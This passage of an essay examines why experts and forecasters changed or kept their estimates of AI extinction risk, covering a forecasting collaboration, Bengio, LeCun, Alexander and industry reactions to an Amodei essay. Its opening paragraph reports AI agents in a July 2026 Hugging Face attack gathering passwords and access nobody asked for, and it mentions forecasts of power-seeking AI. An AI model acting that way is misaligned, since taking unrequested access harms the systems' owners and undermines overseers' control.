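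The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face partly fits this crux. The agents gathered passwords and access that nobody had asked for, but some also ended their own runs, which is the opposite of avoiding shutdown. Sceptics in the collaboration said they distrusted theoretical arguments and would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour. Asking the same 11 people for new estimates would show whether they do.

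The two sides would also have changed their estimates for different reasons. The concerned participants' estimates depended mostly on progress in alignment research, though a war between major powers would also have changed them considerably, perhaps because it would speed up military investment in AI. The sceptics' estimates depended on evidence about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. AI's effect on the economy mattered little to either side.

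This makes replies hard to write. Worried writers tend to answer the questions that worry them, such as whether alignment is hard, and a sceptic might accept the whole answer without becoming much more concerned.

The two groups agreed on much about the longer term. Both thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental tasks by 2100 (the median probability was 90% among sceptics and 88% among the concerned). But the median date they gave for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among sceptics.

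The organisers also asked for the probability of a wider range of disasters over the next thousand years, including AI halving the population or making most people miserable. The sceptics' median estimate was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Many sceptics thought their own low estimates for this century were alarming. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

The sceptics and the concerned group disagreed about more than timing. Many sceptics gave lower estimates of extinction because they thought it would be very hard to kill the last survivors in remote places. But a large gap remained when the question was whether AI would kill more than 60% of people within five years, with the sceptics at 1% and the concerned group at 32%. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, and about how well society would respond.

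The two groups disagreed because the sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived on their continents. The concerned group also put more trust in arguments with many logical steps. Most written replies rely on such arguments, so sceptics would have to trust this kind of reasoning to be persuaded by them.

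The institute has since started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Longterm Wiki describes as a three-year project that collects monthly forecasts from computer scientists, AI industry staff, policy researchers and economists. In its 2026 results, the median superforecaster expected AGI in 2047, only three years earlier than the median expert did. The monthly surveys should record changes of opinion that people might later forget or misremember.

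### Bengio, LeCun and Alexander

Bengio, the best-known researcher to have become worried, doesn't credit a written reply with changing his mind. He says he already knew the arguments. He acted on them only after ChatGPT appeared and he had thought about the future of his children and grandchild.

He could rationally have changed his mind because of ChatGPT, since he had expected AI that capable to be decades away. An argument about dangerous AI matters much more to someone who thinks such AI may arrive in their children's lifetime. He couldn't have learned anything new about AI by thinking about his family, but doing so could have made him unwilling to keep ignoring a risk he already thought possible.

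Bengio's account suggests that a written argument can affect someone years after they read it, once an event makes one of its premises believable. The experiments on readers lasted at most a few months, so they could not have detected this. But ChatGPT might have worried Bengio just as much if he had never known the arguments.

LeCun has not changed his mind, although he is Bengio's friend, worked on the same technology, debated him repeatedly and saw the same events. In September 2026, according to the French business magazine Alliancy, he still considered large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, though he thinks other methods might succeed. If he is right, the danger Bengio describes may come later and from a different kind of system, so a reader can accept LeCun's view of language models and still agree with Bengio about the need to prepare.

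*Why They Disagree*, a study of debates about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast, separates disagreements over definitions, facts, causes and moral values. Bengio and LeCun seem to disagree mainly about facts and causes, since both want AI to benefit people. Such disagreements should be easier to settle than moral ones, but only if the relevant facts can be observed, and nobody can yet observe how an ASI would behave.

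Alexander, who wrote the 2016 FAQ, lowered his estimate of the chance of extinction from AI in *The Extinction Tournament*, published on Astral Codex Ten in July 2023. He wrote that he had put the chance at 33% and found it awkward that experts and superforecasters had given such low estimates. His new estimate was between 20% and 25%.

He did so because so many careful people disagreed with him. He might have moved further if he had known only their numbers, but he had read McCluskey's description of the sceptics' arguments and thought they were the same poor ones he had heard before. He also joked that he was following the example of the superforecasters and experts, who had refused to give way to each other.

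In 2025 and 2026, the clearest changes among prominent writers were about dates. The forecasters behind AI 2027 pushed back their dates for strong AGI and became less sure that the danger was close, but they still thought it was serious. In 2026, the investor Andreessen still expected AI's effects to be overwhelmingly good.

### Reactions to "We Must Pace the Frontier"

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate the speed of progress, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic promised to adopt the first measure on its own.

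According to the news agency ANI, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, agreed too.

These reactions were probably not changes of mind. In 2023, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and Musk signed the letter calling for a six-month pause. In 2026, they became willing to say more about slowing down, and OpenAI also changed what it promised to do.

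Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, implied a few days later that the whole industry didn't need to slow down. He pointed out that Meta had already delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. He could therefore accept that the danger was real and still disagree about who should decide when to stop. President Trump rejected new guardrails altogether and said, according to Axios, that the only one AI needs is a strong, smart president. Two weeks later he signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies on internal controls and outside auditors, while promising never to "stifle" AI.

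Employees of AI companies had written a letter of their own in July 2026. Their opinions are worth hearing because they know things about their companies' systems that outsiders don't. But a signature shows only a person's position on the day they signed, not what they thought a year earlier or whether an essay, an incident or a conversation with a colleague persuaded them to sign.

### Why people moved or stayed where they were

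Events seem to have changed people's views more often than arguments did, though not always in the same direction. ChatGPT made Bengio more worried, while the public reaction to GPT-4 a few months later made three of the concerned forecasters less worried. OpenAI published its report on the Hugging Face attack less than three weeks before Altman agreed with Amodei. The attack may have influenced Altman, but by then he had also promised changes to his company's safety rules, and agreeing publicly with Amodei was consistent with those changes.

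Commercial interest is hard to rule out for executives, because a company loses less by slowing down if its competitors do too, and a coordinated pace may especially suit the leading companies. But it can't explain the gap between the two groups of forecasters. The forecasters had no AI products to sell, and the institute paid them by the hour whatever they concluded, yet the concerned group's final median was more than 160 times the sceptics'. LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist when he debated Bengio, but his employer's interests don't show that his technical objection is wrong.

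Social ties probably matter more than people admit. For both sides in the collaboration, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because people would take a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of important new evidence. That is reasonable for each person, but if everyone in a group waits for the others, the group may change its views much too slowly. Friends can also continue to disagree, as Bengio and LeCun do.

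Cases like these can't show how often replies persuade people. The people we hear about are famous or write for a living, and they may give the explanation that makes them look most thoughtful.

An unchanged public position can be just as misleading. A sceptic who read Bengio's essay and raised their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% would think it ten times more likely. But they would still think it very unlikely, still disagree with Bengio in a debate, and have no particular reason to tell anyone.
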